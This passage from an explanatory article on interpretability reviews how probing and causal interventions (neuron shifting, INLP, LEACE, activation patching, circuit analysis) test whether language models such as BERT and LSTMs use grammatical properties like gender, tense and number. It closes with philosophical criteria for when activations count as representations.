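where q_d(z) is the neuron's average over words with value *z*. The multiplier α_d is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls towards 0 for lower-ranked ones.

A successful shift should change only the property, so the researchers counted how often the predicted word kept its lemma (its dictionary form) but changed its value for that property. If they intervened on tense, "sleeps" becoming "slept" would count as a success, but "makes" becoming "prepared" would not.

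For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons made 49% of predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions kept the lemma but changed gender. Setting the same neurons to zero made 1% of predictions wrong and changed the gender of none. For most combinations of language, attribute and layer, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12, did not affect the output. Zeroing 600 to 700 made BERT predict mostly nonsensical punctuation.

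If only zeroing had been tested, the 50 neurons would have seemed not to matter. The results probably differ because the other 718 neurons still encode the original gender. Zeroing the 50 leaves that information in place, whereas a large shift in the opposite direction outweighs it.

The best ranking for probing was not the best for intervention. For Spanish gender, the table gives the share of predictions that kept the lemma and changed gender, at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping. The number of neurons is in brackets:

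| Layer | Linear weights | Gaussian probe | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Probeless usually trailed the other two rankings in probing, but here it had the highest success rate at every layer. It also did best in most of the other tests on multilingual BERT. An exception was English tense, where linear weights had a slightly higher success rate at all three layers, though with about twice as many neurons. In XLM-R, linear weights and Probeless shared the lead. The Gaussian probe, whose ranking was the best for probing with few neurons, generally came last.

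Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons the model uses. But Probeless picks the neurons whose averages differ most between values, and the intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to that difference. Its neurons are therefore shifted the most, which could explain some of their greater effect, including the larger number of unrelated errors they caused. Applying the same total shift to the neurons from each ranking would separate the two explanations.

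### How models use grammatical number

Subject–verb agreement is a convenient test of whether a model uses the information it encodes, because a model cannot reliably choose between "greet" and "greets" without information about the subject's number. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 neurons. They set each neuron to zero in turn and measured how often the model still preferred the correct verb.

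Removing either of two neurons had an especially large effect. Without neuron 776, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" fell from 92% to 48%. Without neuron 988, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" fell from 87% to 54%. Neuron 776 mattered only for plural subjects and neuron 988 only for singular ones, and neither mattered much when the verb came directly after the subject.

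The network's equations show how these neurons work. An LSTM neuron updates its memory C at each word by

C_t = f_t C_{t−1} + i_t C̃_t

where C̃_t is new information, and the gates f_t and i_t, which lie between 0 and 1, control how much old information stays and how much new information enters. At a singular subject, the input gate of neuron 988 opens and stores the number. It is then almost closed until the verb, so "cars" cannot overwrite what the neuron has stored. The neuron's outgoing weights also differ between singular and plural verb forms, so its value directly favours one over the other.

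Lakretz and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict the subject's number from the network without the two neurons. The probe did well at the subject and for a few words afterwards, but its area under the ROC curve fell to nearly 0 around the second noun, meaning that it consistently predicted the wrong number. The remaining neurons encode the number of the latest noun, which is enough when the subject is close to the verb. The subject's number is thus predictable from much of the network, but only the two neurons reliably encode it after another noun.

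The sentences in a test can determine whether a neuron seems to matter. Removing neuron 776 lowered accuracy on natural sentences from 94% to 75%. Removing neuron 988 had little effect on those sentences, but carefully built sentences revealed its role.

Lasri and colleagues studied the same task in BERT. A linear probe removed nearly all uncertainty about the grammatical number of nouns and verbs at every layer, so probing alone could not show where BERT passes number from the subject to the verb. They used INLP to remove number separately from nouns, verbs and masked verbs, then checked whether BERT still chose the right verb form. They found that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number, but in different subspaces for nouns and verbs. Number passes from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together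 also predicted number very well, so one could easily have assumed that they share an encoding.

Generative models show a similar gap between the information a probe could find and the information that affects the verb the model produces. Solinsky and Pakhomov found more features in Pythia-70M that marked plural nouns than features that changed the verb when altered.

### Limits of causal evidence

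An intervention can still lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a model uses a property. Erasing the property may leave information that a later layer can use, damage other properties, or produce vectors that do not normally occur in the model. Even a removal that avoids these problems may have no effect because another mechanism in the model compensates for the loss.

#### Traces that erasure leaves behind

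INLP and LEACE remove only the information that a linear probe can recover, but the next layer of a transformer is nonlinear. In the earlier example, a verb is past tense if the product of two neurons is positive. Both tenses have the same average vector, so LEACE would change nothing, and an MLP could still compute the product and recover the tense. The LEACE paper suggests that erasing a property so that no nonlinear function can recover it is intractable in general, since a vector could contain the property in encrypted form.

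Later layers can also recover removed information in practice. With words visible, Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers and then probed the layers after it. The probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Removing the information from a later layer lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points.

Even the guarantee against linear probes is limited. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples by label when its average is the same for each label. Suppose a score is −1 for 90% of past-tense verbs and 9 for the rest, while for present-tense verbs it is 1 for 90% and −9 for the rest. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy would give this score no weight. But a cutoff at 0 classifies 90% of the verbs correctly, and a single ReLU neuron could apply it.

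#### Damage to other properties

A probe can put weight on features unrelated to the property of interest. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), Kumar, Tan and Sharma show that this happens even in a setting designed to favour the probe. This matters because removing the probe's direction can change those features too. For the vector (t + n, n) above, the probe's weights are (1, −1), so removing its direction alters *n* as well as tense.

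LEACE reduces this damage but cannot separate properties that are correlated in the data. If most past-tense verbs in a dataset come from news reports, the difference between the average vectors for the two tenses will also reflect style. Making the averages equal removes some of the information about style, and that loss could explain any drop in performance. Removing random directions does not control for this, because they are unlikely to carry much information about style.

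Checking the type of error helps, as Antverg and Belinkov did by counting only changes that kept the lemma. An overall drop in word prediction performance doesn't show what type of errors occurred.

#### Unnatural vectors

An altered vector may lie far outside the range that later layers received in training. Suppose a neuron averages 1 for masculine words and −1 for feminine ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Adding 8 times the difference between these averages moves a feminine word from −1 to 15, which is 14 standard deviations above the masculine average. A change in the output then shows that the model responds to the neuron, but the model could respond much more weakly to ordinary values. Antverg and Belinkov chose a multiplier of 8 because smaller ones changed the property less often and larger ones caused more unrelated errors.

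A less disruptive method is activation patching, which copies values from one real run of the model into another. Barez and colleagues describe a version for probes. The researcher runs the model on a sentence with the property, extracts the part of the vector that the probe reads, and inserts it into a run on a sentence without the property. If the output shifts towards the property, that part of the vector contains information the model uses. The inserted values are realistic in size, but combining them with the rest of the second vector may produce a vector that never occurs naturally.

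#### Backup mechanisms

Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance does not show that a model ignores the removed information, since another part of the vector or another path through the network may compensate. For example, Shilov and colleagues found that removing any one of six "an" neurons had almost no effect, while removing all six had a large effect.

This seems to conflict with Ravichander and colleagues, who write that if a model keeps its accuracy after a property is suppressed, the property is not necessary for the task. Both can be right, because a model that keeps its accuracy after a complete removal can do the task without the property but may still have been using it before. If the removal is incomplete, as when a researcher zeroes only a few of many redundant neurons, unchanged accuracy does not even show that the model can do the task without the property.

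#### Consistent or specific circuits

Other researchers look for a circuit, the whole set of model parts that produces a behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent from one example to the next and specific to one task. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of parts with the highest estimated effect on the answer. The task's circuit was the set of parts kept for at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons.

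Circuits of attention heads and MLPs were consistent across examples. With the main method for estimating effects, a task's circuit covered a median of 89% of each example's parts. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did. Most tasks shared the same MLPs, so the circuits mainly identified parts that the models need regardless of the task. Removing a neuron circuit hurt its own task far more than other tasks, but neuron circuits were inconsistent, covering a median of only 4% of each example's neurons.

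The choice of method affected which parts a circuit contained more than the choice of task did. For the same task, two ways of estimating effects produced circuits of attention heads and MLPs that shared only 23% of their combined parts, while the main method produced circuits for two different tasks that shared 56%. The specificity test applies to grammar too, though none of the six tasks concerned it. If shifting 50 "gender" neurons changed number or tense as often as gender, the result would not show that those neurons encode gender in particular.

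### When information counts as a representation

Philosophers have asked what activations must do, beyond carrying information, to represent a property. Harding's *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023) proposed three criteria, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

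Probing tests the information criterion, and intervention tests the use criterion. A model misrepresents something only if a vector encodes the wrong value and the model uses that value. Suppose a model is given "the boy near the cars" and continues with "greet" instead of "greets". If its vectors encode the subject as plural, the model has misrepresented the subject, which explains the mistake. If they encode it as singular, the mistake must have arisen elsewhere.

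A researcher can test the first explanation by correcting the encoding. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe for grammatical number on an LSTM language model and used the probe's gradients to adjust the model's internal states. This had little effect on word prediction in general, but the model chose the right verb form more often on sentences designed to test agreement. The improvement suggests that some of the model's errors came from encoding number wrongly, and that the model used the encoding the probe found.

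Whether an encoding is wrong depends on what it is supposed to represent. After "the boy near the cars", most of the number neurons that Lakretz and colleagues found encode a plural. That is wrong if they represent the number of the subject, "boy", but correct if they represent the number of the latest noun, "cars". Deciding between these interpretations requires examining how the neurons behave across many sentences and how the rest of the network uses them.

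*Representation in large language models* accepts criteria close to Harding's first two but rejects the third, which requires that misrepresentation be possible. Harding includes this criterion so that representation can explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation why it fails. The paper replies that neither explains anything alone, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of error. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. That suits a researcher studying agreement in BERT, but it means the same vector could represent grammatical number for one task and not for another.

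*Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes levels of representation and allows for misrepresentation even without evidence that the model uses the information. If only linearly readable information counts as usable, the mistakes of the best possible linear probe may count as misrepresentations. The paper adds that a usable format may not be enough for representation if the information never reaches another part of the system. On that view, a neuron that predicts tense perfectly does not represent tense for the model if every later layer multiplies its output by zero.
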